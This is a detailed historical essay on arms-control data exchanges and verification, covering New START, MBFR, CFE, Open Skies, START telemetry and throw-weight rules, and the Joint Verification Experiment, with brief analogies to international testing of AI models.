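Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks nuclear forces, explains in *New START Data Exchange* that the United States gave an unclassified version of the memorandum to anyone who asked. It did not publish the document, apparently because Russia objected. The unclassified version included figures for individual weapons and facilities, so countries outside the treaty could follow the two arsenals.

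### New START

START expired in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, entered into force on 5 February 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The biggest change in the data, described in the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026), was that each side declared how many warheads were actually on each deployed missile instead of multiplying missiles by an agreed number. Every missile and bomber, mobile or not, had a unique identifier.

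Each side could carry out ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Inspecting even ten missiles a year can discourage cheating. If a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors picked ten missiles at random, the chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Over three years and 30 missiles, it would rise to about 96%. The real odds would have been somewhat lower, because some of the ten inspections went to bomber bases and the inspectors had to choose a base first. Inspectors also had little chance of catching a country that overloaded only two or three missiles, though so few would hardly have affected the nuclear balance.

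New START kept a fixed rule for bombers, counting each as one warhead although it could carry 16 to 20. It did so because neither side normally kept weapons on board, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

Eight more inspections a year covered sites that held only non-deployed weapons. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could look for it. The treaty required much less sharing of flight-test data than START had.

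In the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), arms-control specialist Edward Ifft writes that the United States and Russia exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, or five to six a day, and that a complete set of data would fill about 100 pages. The governments treated nearly all of it as classified. After the first exchange, an American official told Kristensen that none of the data would be released, except perhaps some very general numbers. Outsiders therefore risked learning less than they had under START, even though the two governments knew more about each other's missiles.

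American commanders valued the data. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) reports that General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that the treaty gave the United States visibility into Russian nuclear forces. But the exchange covered only what the treaty limited. Hyten worried about new kinds of Russian weapons that the treaty didn't cover, and other officials pointed to Russia's growing stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons. Neither START nor New START counted warheads in storage, which either side could load onto missiles and bombers. China, whose arsenal was also growing, belonged to neither treaty.

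### Suspension and expiry

Inspections stopped before the data exchanges did. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, and when the United States was ready to resume them in 2022, Russia refused. On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded by withholding its own.

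According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), Putin's conditions for Russia's return were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France be included in arms-control talks. These conditions had little to do with missile data. Russian officials also rejected what they called compartmentalisation, the practice of keeping nuclear talks separate from other disputes. The exchange had depended on that separation. Once Russia abandoned it, the exchange was vulnerable even though both sides had been broadly satisfied with how the monitoring worked.

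In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for another year after the treaty's end, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States apparently never gave a formal answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and so did its ban on interfering with the other side's satellites and other national technical means, the main source of information that remained. A day later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control could no longer be "a bilateral issue between the United States and Russia", and that future agreements had to include China. China had just repeated that it would not join nuclear disarmament talks for the time being.

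### Estimates without the data

American intelligence could still partly monitor Russia's nuclear forces after the data exchanges stopped in 2023. The State Department continued to report that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Its report for 2024 said that Russia was "probably close to the deployed warhead limit" for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The United States based this judgement on national technical means alone.

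The Federation of American Scientists cites the finding as a sign of how capable those means are, and the comparison with the missile gap supports that view. During the missile gap, the agencies' error was many times the size of the real Soviet force, while in 2024 they were discussing a possible excess of a few warheads over 1,550. But they had inspected Russian missiles until 2020 and received Russian data until 2023, so they were probably updating a good earlier count. They also qualified the finding with "probably" and "may", whereas the old lists would have given them Russia's declared number and inspections would have let them check it missile by missile.

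The estimate is likely to get worse. Ifft writes in a commentary for the European Leadership Network that satellites can still monitor silos, submarines and bombers well, but that deployed warheads are becoming harder to monitor without inspections. The number of deployed warheads is also the easiest thing to change. The Federation estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarines. That would increase a force at the treaty limit by roughly 40 to 45% without any new silos that satellites could photograph. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines within months, and up to 400 more to its ICBMs over a longer period.

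Without the data, the Federation expects planners on both sides to rely more on worst-case assumptions. American interest in a larger force did grow. In October 2023 a bipartisan congressional commission recommended a range of options for expanding it, and in June 2024 a White House official said the country might need to deploy more weapons. It is hard to know how much the missing data contributed, because China's build-up was also a reason to expand.

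Putin's offer would have kept New START's limits without its verification. Ifft suggests that the two governments could also exchange some New START data while they negotiate a new treaty, to reduce uncertainty and worst-case planning. They could do this before agreeing on any new limits.

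## How did CFE declarations and Open Skies flights work, and why did they break down?

START tracked two countries' missiles and bombers, but in Europe 22 countries had tens of thousands of tanks and guns and could move most of them by road or rail. Two agreements made these forces easier to see. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the 22 signed in November 1990, each member declared its heavy weapons every year and let inspectors count them. Under the Treaty on Open Skies of 1992, members flew unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory. Russia has since left both treaties, and the United States has left Open Skies.

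The CFE negotiators could learn from the failure of earlier talks on troop cuts, in which NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact spent more than fifteen years without agreeing how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had.

### The argument over Warsaw Pact soldiers

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna in October 1973. They covered troops in East and West Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The West wanted each alliance to cut its ground forces there to about 700,000 men. The negotiators needed to know how many troops each alliance had in the area before they could work out how many would have to leave.

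In July 1973, before the talks began, the CIA reported that the Soviet Union probably had 460,000 ground troops in the area, not the 390,000 the Americans had previously estimated. Two White House officials complained to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that their data was "turning to jelly". Their memorandum appears in *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*, a collection of American diplomatic records. Under one American proposal, the new count raised the required Soviet withdrawal from 83,000 men to 153,000.

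That November the West told the East that the Warsaw Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area and NATO had 777,000. The East gave no figures until June 1976. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, reports that it then put the Pact's ground troops at 805,000, more than 150,000 below the latest Western estimate. To get down to 700,000, the Pact had to withdraw 105,000 men by the Eastern count and more than 260,000 by the Western count.

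Different counting rules may explain part of the gap. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted everyone who did a job that ground forces normally do. A man in army uniform who worked on building sites might count as a soldier under the first rule but not under the second. In March 1978 both sides broke their totals down further, which showed that they disagreed mostly about Soviet and Polish troops. Three months later the East accepted the 700,000 ceiling, but only if the West accepted its figures. Both sides updated their data in 1980, and the gap was still about 150,000.

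The West wanted figures for each division. The East replied that the West was using the dispute to find out how Eastern forces were organised, and the West could not promise that one more level of detail would settle the matter. Both sides had a point, because the only way to resolve the disagreement was to reveal more, and the East wanted to keep that extra detail secret. Two governments that disagreed about an AI model's score could end up in the same position if neither could explain its result without revealing how it had set up the test.

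The East also had a motive to count low, since a smaller total meant a smaller withdrawal. Bluth, an international relations scholar who used archival material that became available later, writes that the East tried to preserve its military advantages while constraining West Germany's forces. It may therefore have chosen its counting rule to keep its total low.

In December 1985 the West gave up its demand for agreed figures, which Geoffrey Howe, the British foreign secretary, called the main obstacle to progress "for many years" (Hansard, 1985). Under the new proposal, 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet troops would leave first. Both alliances would then promise not to add forces for three years, and would exchange and verify figures during that time. This moved the argument from data to verification. In May 1986 the United States complained that the East had rejected the Western plan and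 gone back to verification ideas two or three years old (Reagan Library, 1986). The talks ended without agreement on 2 February 1989 (Hansard, 1989).

Just before they ended, the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures on its forces for the first time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*, the Pact's defence ministers said the figures showed "rough parity" with NATO. Air Force Magazine (1989) printed both alliances' counts:

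| | Warsaw Pact, NATO's count | NATO, NATO's count | Warsaw Pact, its own count | NATO, Warsaw Pact's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 16,424 | 59,470 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 14,458 | 71,560 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 3,977 | 7,876 | 7,130 |

The Warsaw Pact reported about 8,000 more tanks than NATO thought it had. It could still claim something like parity overall because it counted nearly twice as many NATO tanks as NATO did, and almost four times as much NATO artillery. The two alliances used different counting rules, including on whether to count equipment in storage. They could not usefully compare totals until they agreed on what to count.

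### What each country declared

CFE counted equipment instead of people, and it defined five categories in detail: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, each alliance could keep no more than 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Armoured combat vehicles also had a ceiling.

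The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* reproduces the rules for declarations. Every 15 December, each member sent all the others a declaration of the forces it would have on 1 January, whereas START's updates came every six months. The declaration set out the chain of command down to brigades or regiments. For each unit with equipment in the five categories, it gave the name, the peacetime location with coordinates, and the number of weapons of each type. An officer in Bonn could therefore find a particular Hungarian tank regiment on a map and see how many tanks of each model it was supposed to have.

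The declarations also covered places and objects that might otherwise have caused confusion:

- Members listed storage depots, repair units, training schools and military airfields.
- They declared "look-alikes", vehicles that resembled armoured personnel carriers or infantry fighting vehicles but fell outside the limits.
- They reported tanks and other weapons held by internal security forces or waiting for export.
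- If a base had lost all its listed equipment but the army still used it, they kept reporting it for three years.

Between declarations, a member had to give 42 days' notice of any permanent change to the organisation of its forces. It also had five days to report a change of 10% or more in a unit's holdings in any one category. A regiment with 90 tanks could therefore gain up to eight without reporting the change.

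The negotiators had each country declare its own holdings when it signed the treaty, rather than trying again to agree on figures first. Each country had 90 days to correct its declaration, and inspectors would check the holdings once the treaty was in force.

### How inspectors checked the declarations

Under the CFE Treaty, each country declared its "objects of verification", the units that inspectors could visit, and had to accept a number of inspections equal to a percentage of them. The percentage was 20% in the first 120 days, 10% a year during the three years of reductions, 20% in the next 120 days, and 15% a year after that.

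Under the rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection*, the inspecting country announced its team at least 36 hours before arrival, naming the airport or border crossing it would use but not the base it would inspect. Between one and 16 hours after landing, the team chose a declared site, and the host normally had nine hours to get it there. Inspectors received a map and a briefing when they reached the site. If the base had fewer tanks than declared, the host had to say where the others were; if it had more, the host had to say where the extra ones came from and how long they would stay.

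Up to nine inspectors then counted the equipment. They could enter any building where listed equipment was normally present, but the host could keep them out of rooms whose only doors were two metres wide or less, too narrow for a tank. The host could also refuse to open containers less than two metres in any dimension and could cover sensitive equipment, but it then had to declare whether the container or cover concealed anything that the treaty counted.

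The host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site. Members could also ask to inspect an area of up to 65 square kilometres elsewhere, but the host could refuse these challenge inspections.

Suppose a country declared 1,000 units and hid surplus tanks at ten of them. If inspectors visited 150 randomly chosen units in a year, they would have about an 80% chance of visiting at least one of the ten. The inspections were therefore good at catching false figures for declared bases. A cheating country would have done better to hide its tanks at an undeclared site, where the other members had to rely on satellites and on inspections the country could refuse.

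Watson (2020) credits the treaty with the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons and counts more than 5,000 inspections.

### The Soviet declaration of 1990

On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, delegates put stacks of data books on long tables in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna and went round collecting each other's. An American negotiator, Lynn Hansen, remembered the "aura of a bazaar". Within days the Americans and others were questioning the Soviet books. A history of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists gives these figures for Soviet equipment west of the Urals:

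| | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 |

The total had fallen by 55% in little more than two years. American officials told President Bush that the Soviet Union had left out between 20,000 and 40,000 items.

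Soviet diplomats explained that the army had destroyed, exported or converted some of the equipment and sent much of the rest beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. According to the history, more than 50,000 items went east. The move was legal because nobody had signed the treaty yet, and it left the Soviet Union with much less equipment to destroy. To meet its treaty limit of 13,150 tanks, the Soviet Union had to get rid of about 7,500 from its November 1990 figure, whereas it would have had to get rid of more than 28,000 from its July 1988 figure.

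The move also reduced the number of inspections. Units that had lost all their listed equipment were no longer objects of verification, and the Soviet total of such objects fell from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000. With annual inspections set at 15% of that total, the number fell from 225 to fewer than 150.

The Americans had less reason to be surprised than they suggested. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, had sent the US secretary of state, James Baker, detailed figures in a letter dated 13 October, and the chief of the Soviet General Staff had described many of the movements at a Pentagon press conference. By January 1991, according to the history, US intelligence had cut its estimate of the missing equipment to 2,000–3,000 items. *Moscow's CFE Data Proves to Be False*, a press report in the CIA's online archive, instead gives a revised figure of 17,000. It also quotes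 an American official who said some weapons reached their destination beyond the Urals about a month after the signing. The declaration should have included any that were still west of the Urals at the signing.

Even on the higher estimate, fewer than half of the original 40,000 missing items were still counted as missing. According to the history, the first American figure was further from the truth than the Soviet declaration, so when a declaration disagrees with an intelligence estimate, the estimate may be wrong.

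### Tanks that joined the navy

A second dispute was harder to settle because the parties knew where the equipment was but disagreed about whether the treaty covered it. The Soviet military had transferred three motor rifle divisions to the naval infantry and set up new coastal defence forces. Together these naval units had 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated nuclear missiles, had another 1,701 armoured vehicles. Moscow argued that CFE did not cover these organisations. The other 21 signatories replied that the treaty counted such equipment regardless of which part of the military owned it.

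In December 1990 the American negotiator James Woolsey told the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". The Soviet Union corrected its declaration in February, conceding some smaller groups of equipment but still leaving out almost 5,500 items held by the navy, the rocket forces and civil defence. Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. He later told his Soviet counterpart that only one of the 22 signatories had changed the rules.

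The two governments reached a compromise after the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, visited Washington in May 1991. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official American commentary, explains the terms. The naval units kept their equipment but could not add to it. In exchange, the Soviet Union would remove an equal number of weapons from the treaty area, on top of its existing obligations. It had to destroy or convert half of them there, and could withdraw the rest and destroy an equivalent number beyond the Urals. Half of the 933 tanks came to 466.5, which the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up to 467. The naval units would be open to challenge inspections, and the rocket forces' vehicles got a separate cap.

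Neither side had to abandon its reading of the treaty. The drafters referred to the disputed weapons as equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", which avoided saying whether the treaty limited them. The other 20 signatories accepted the arrangement, and the United States ratified the treaty that December.

The British government told Parliament in March 1991 that the stockpile of equipment moved east of the Urals was not illegal but was potentially threatening (Hansard, 1991). The Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 7,000 artillery pieces and 1,500 armoured vehicles there by the end of 1995. The pledge was only politically binding and allowed no inspections, but Moscow promised to leave enough visible evidence for other countries to check by national technical means. Six weeks before the deadline, Russia said it could not afford to finish. The Federation of American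 Scientists records that the treaty members accepted a new deadline of 2000. Russia agreed to display tanks that had stood out in the weather with their hatches and engine covers open, and to let foreign experts examine them.

Any data exchange has to define what it covers, and a government can move things out of its scope before the exchange begins. An AI assessment limited to commercial models would have the same weakness if a company could hand its best model to a defence ministry beforehand.

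### How an Open Skies flight worked

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's aircraft, but Moscow refused. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989 and extended it to the other members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The resulting treaty entered into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members.

The *Open Skies Treaty*, as published by the Alva Myrdal Centre, gives each country a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept, and an active quota, the number it may conduct. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two were equal for each country, and no member could conduct more than half of the flights another had to accept. Spain, for example, had a quota of four, so no single country could fly over it more than twice a year. The members negotiated each year who would fly over whom.

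An Open Skies member that wants to fly over another member's military bases gives at least 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrives. Members have already certified the type of aircraft and its sensors, and on arrival the host checks that nobody has altered them. The host may insist on supplying its own aircraft instead, which removes the fear of hidden equipment. The visitors then hand over a plan with the route and altitude. The Moscow Times (2020) reports that the host gets 24 hours' notice of the route and may suggest changes. According to the Congressional Research Service (2016), it can do so because of weather or flight safety, but it cannot close any part of its territory.

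Host representatives fly on board and watch the crew operate the cameras. The visitors must finish within 96 hours of arriving. The host then receives a copy of the images, and any other member can ask for one.

The Open Skies Treaty allowed four kinds of sensor: still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and radar. It limited still cameras to details of 30 centimetres or larger, which was enough to tell a tank from a truck. Because a camera records finer detail at lower altitudes, this limit in effect set a minimum altitude for each camera. The infrared and radar images were coarser.

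The notice period also protected secrets. A host had roughly four days between the first notice and the flight, which was enough time to stop a sensitive exercise or move a new aircraft into a hangar, but not to hide an air base or an armoured division. Open Skies was therefore much better at showing where large forces were than at revealing new technology.

### What the flights were worth

Most Open Skies members had no reconnaissance satellites. The treaty let them photograph Russian bases themselves or get another member's photographs, so they did not have to rely on what the United States chose to show them. They could also share aircraft and fly joint missions to save money.

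Open Skies flights gave the United States little extra detail, because its satellites could already see more. By the treaty's last years, even commercial satellites offered images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. But a government that publishes a secret satellite photograph reveals something about the satellite, and the accused country can call the picture a fake. Russia could not easily call an Open Skies photograph a fake, because its own officers had been on the aircraft and its government had a copy. Aircraft could also fly beneath clouds that blocked a satellite's cameras.

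States could also use the flights to send a political message. In December 2018, after Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States and several allies made a special flight over Ukraine to show support for the country.

### The end of CFE

CFE set limits for two alliances, and one of them dissolved in 1991, before the treaty had entered into force. The Soviet Union broke up a few months later. Russia inherited special limits on its forces in the north and in the Caucasus, known as the flanks. Negotiators had written these limits for a much larger country in a more peaceful time. By June 1993 the Russian defence minister was demanding a revision, and the general staff wanted to exempt 400 tanks, 2,420 armoured vehicles and 820 artillery pieces so that it could field another division. War in Chechnya, in the southern flank, made the limits harder to keep.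 Dunay's *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* calls CFE "a document of peace" because its rules could not cope with violent conflict.

The members relaxed the flank limits in 1996. In 1999, at a summit in Istanbul, they signed an adapted treaty that replaced the alliance ceilings with national ones. Russia also committed there to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO countries refused to ratify the adapted treaty until it did. Russia ratified it in 2004 and argued that the troops had nothing to do with the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined NATO that year. They had never been CFE members, so no limits applied to any forces NATO might station there.

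On 14 July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend its obligations under the CFE treaty after 150 days, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (2023). The 150 days matched the notice the original treaty required for withdrawal. Russia objected to NATO's expansion, the Baltic states' absence from the treaty, American plans for bases in Bulgaria and Romania, and the failure to ratify the adapted treaty. From December 2007 it no longer accepted inspections or supplied the detailed declarations.

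NATO members kept sending Russia their data for almost four years, hoping it would return. In November 2011 the United States and its allies stopped, but they continued the exchange with the other members. Russia left the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, blaming NATO's enlargement, particularly Finland's accession. The same day, NATO announced that its members in the treaty would suspend it for as long as necessary because they did not want to be bound by rules that Russia ignored.

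Russia complained mostly about the limits and which countries they applied to. It had few objections to how the declarations worked, but it could not reject the limits and keep the exchange without negotiating a new agreement. This is an argument for keeping an AI assessment separate from any limits on AI, but New START's data exchange collapsed over Ukraine even though Russia said it would respect that treaty's limits. CFE may still be a useful source of definitions, and Simonet (2025) suggests that its categories and procedures could help with a ceasefire in Ukraine.

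### The end of Open Skies

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave Open Skies, and left that November. It accused Russia of breaking the rule that all territory must be open to flights. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It had also barred flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, and in 2019 it refused to let an aircraft photograph a large military exercise. The American government also said that Russia was using its own flights to photograph American infrastructure that it might attack. The Moscow Times reported that it accused Russia of having "weaponized the treaty".

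Russia answered each of the main complaints. It said that a long Polish flight over Kaliningrad in 2014 had disrupted civil aviation, and it cited safety as its reason for refusing the flight over the exercise. It also applied the treaty's ban on flights within ten kilometres of a non-member country to Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it recognised as countries. No Western government accepted this argument, because doing so would have meant recognising the two regions. The United States had meanwhile retaliated by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii.

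After the United States left Open Skies, its allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the photographs on, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share images with the United States and that it could continue to photograph American bases in Europe. Their replies did not satisfy Russia, which began to withdraw in January 2021. In May the Biden administration told Russia that the United States would not rejoin, and Russia left in December.

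The sharing rule had made Open Skies valuable to countries without satellites. After the United States left the treaty, the same rule gave Russia a reason to leave. The remaining members can still fly over each other, but no longer over the United States or Russia, the two countries the treaty was chiefly about.

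## Which arms-control exchanges measured performance instead of counting equipment?

Counting AI models the way inspectors count tanks would reveal little about what the models can do. Closer precedents are cases where the United States and the Soviet Union measured how well a weapon performed. Under START they shared readings from missile test flights and recorded how heavy a load each type of missile could carry. In 1988 their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Researchers have also designed ways to check that a warhead is genuine without revealing how it is built.

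### Readings from a missile in flight

During a test flight, a missile's instruments measure things such as acceleration and radio the readings, called telemetry, to the ground. A rival can pick up the same signals, though not always well. At the time of the START talks, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, judged in its memo *Telemetry Signal Parameters* that Soviet practices allowed collection that was "adequate but not robust". The office wanted the Soviets at least to keep transmitting at the same power, and it also recommended exchanging telemetry tapes.

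START's *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required a country that test-flew a missile to give the other side tapes of everything the missile had broadcast, no later than 65 days after the flight. Since a tape was a string of bits, the country also had to explain the format, including how many bits made up each number and how the missile had compressed the data. But it had to name and convert only the readings that the other side needed to work out the missile's acceleration, when its stages separated, and when it released its re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads.

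Suppose one number on the tape is 2,000. The testing country explains that this is the first stage's acceleration in units of 0.02 metres per second squared, so the missile was accelerating at 40 metres per second squared. The next number might be fuel pressure, which the country can leave unlabelled.

The country also had to supply a profile of the missile's acceleration, with at least five values a second and a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared. The same engine accelerates a heavier load more slowly, so analysts could use the profile to estimate how much the missile was carrying.

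START restricted encryption to tests of retired missile types and up to two tests a year of one existing type. Even then, a country could encrypt only readings from the front section after it had separated from the rest of the missile. As a re-entry vehicle falls through the atmosphere, the hot charged gas around it also blocks its radio, so the vehicle has to record its readings on board. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the vehicle had to broadcast some of those readings afterwards, where possible, which helped the other side check that the tapes were authentic.

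Each country also needed the right machine to play the other's tapes. Russia supplied processing units, which the US National Security Agency used between 1994 and 2009, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*. The rules in the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* barred each side from publishing the other's telemetry without permission.

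New START reduced the exchange to at most five tests a year for each side. The Arms Control Association explains that the two governments no longer needed such extensive data because the treaty did not limit new types of missile. New START's telemetry annex also excluded readings from re-entry vehicles. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, complained that the two governments had agreed to share data from only one test in a year, and that Russia would probably choose an ageing missile. The complaint has some merit, because an exchange meant to promote openness is much less useful if each side can pick its least interesting test.

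A joint AI test could follow START by having a developer hand over a complete record of a model's answers and explain only what the other side needs to score them. START's independent check would be much harder to reproduce. The United States could record a Soviet missile's broadcast with its own antennas and compare it with the tape the Soviets supplied, but a model running in a company's data centre broadcasts nothing. A rival would have to trust the company's record or send its own observers.

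### How much a missile can carry

Telemetry helped each side check throw-weight, roughly the weight a missile can send towards its target. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more or heavier warheads. The US State Department's *START Treaty* limits the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 metric tons.

The negotiators had to define throw-weight exactly. For most missiles, it was the weight of everything the final stage carried, such as re-entry vehicles, decoys and the device that released them. A country could have cheated by testing a missile with a heavy load, dropping part of it just before the engine stopped, and leaving that part out of the figure. To prevent this, the rules counted anything released once the final stage was within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed. At Soviet insistence, they left out the shroud that protects the front of the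 missile during ascent.

For an existing type of missile, the official throw-weight was the greatest that any test flight had demonstrated. For a new type, the demonstrated throw-weight also had to be at least the heaviest load that its owner calculated it could carry 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 kilometres for a submarine-launched missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight*, each country could use its own method of calculation but had to make standard assumptions, including full fuel tanks and a spherical, non-rotating Earth.

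Suppose a country tests a new ICBM with loads of up to 1,980 kilograms, but the missile's calculated throw-weight is 2,130 kilograms. The country then has to fly the missile with at least 2,130 kilograms. If it flies exactly that much, the official throw-weight is 2,150 kilograms, because the treaty rounded throw-weight to the nearest 50 kilograms.

The first seven flights of a new missile normally did not count, because its design might still change and early Soviet tests often carried extra instruments. But an early flight counted if its throw-weight exceeded the best later result by more than 20% or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. A country therefore could not demonstrate a very heavy load in early flights and then declare a much lower throw-weight.

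The two sides still disagreed about one missile. If a missile's final stage released the re-entry vehicles itself, the rules also counted the weight of that stage and its remaining fuel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-weight Protocol* records that the Americans thought both sides had written this rule for the Soviet SS-N-23. Once the text was largely settled, the Soviets announced that none of their missiles, including the SS-N-23, were of this kind. The United States let them calculate the SS-N-23's throw-weight in the ordinary way, but reserved the right to object if they did the same for a similar new missile.

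Such disputes did not delay the exchange. The initial figures for existing missiles counted as agreed, unlike most of the data in START's memorandum. If the two sides later disagreed about a new figure, the owner's number stood until their joint commission settled it. Each country checked the other's figures by national technical means. The owner of a new missile had to announce two test flights in advance so the other side could prepare to observe them.

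The United States and China could similarly agree to count a model's best result under standard conditions, and to round it to reveal less detail. But they could not set a comparable minimum. Engineers can calculate what a missile should be able to lift, but nobody has a reliable formula for the best score an AI model could achieve. That score depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time and further training. A rival that suspected a score was too low therefore could not calculate what it should have been.

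### The argument over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, barred underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States estimated the size, or yield, of Soviet tests from seismic waves that it recorded outside the Soviet Union. Its analysts used the formula

m = A + B log q + c

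where m is the strength of the waves, q is the yield in kilotons, A and B are constants based on explosions of known yield, and c is a correction for geology.

The correction mattered because the Americans had derived their constants from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock beneath the Soviet sites weakened them much less, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield. The United States had seen this effect on its own territory in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska.

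In 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above the limit. The following year its scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, blame this choice for repeated American accusations between 1981 and 1990 that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, had likewise traced the accusations to a failure to account properly for geology.

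Officials also misrepresented the margin of error. Seismic estimates had an uncertainty of a factor of two, which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and was just as likely to measure 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could not rely on the error to hide the test's size.

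Analysts could also have reduced the uncertainty by combining independent methods. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is K^(1/√Z). For methods with a factor of two, the combined factor is 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. Combining methods reduces only random errors, so the United States would still have needed explosions of known yield at the Soviet sites to correct for the geology.

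### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and a larger explosion shortens it faster. The administration said the result would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock. But the method depended on knowing exactly where the bomb and cable were. For a test near 150 kilotons, a one-metre error in the distance between them changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

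The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to try their methods of measuring nuclear explosions together. According to a statement by Reagan (Reagan Library, 1988), each would host one explosion, and the other's scientists would be there to measure it. The first took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in September near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Both teams brought their own equipment to both sites, and the Soviets let the Americans bring a drilling rig to Semipalatinsk. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the Nevada test cost $25 million and was held only to demonstrate the monitoring equipment.

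Troy Wade, who took part in the negotiations, recalled that both delegations included intelligence agents (the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004)). The two teams still worked together well. Another participant, quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, considered the experiments the key to all later cooperation between the two countries' nuclear scientists.

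The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX had measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield, using the method that American officials had dismissed. American officials insisted that the test had been below the limit. They were probably right, because a method accurate to a factor of 1.3 could give anything from about 108 to 182 kilotons for a 140-kiloton explosion. But the Soviet Union could have used the same argument to defend its own tests.

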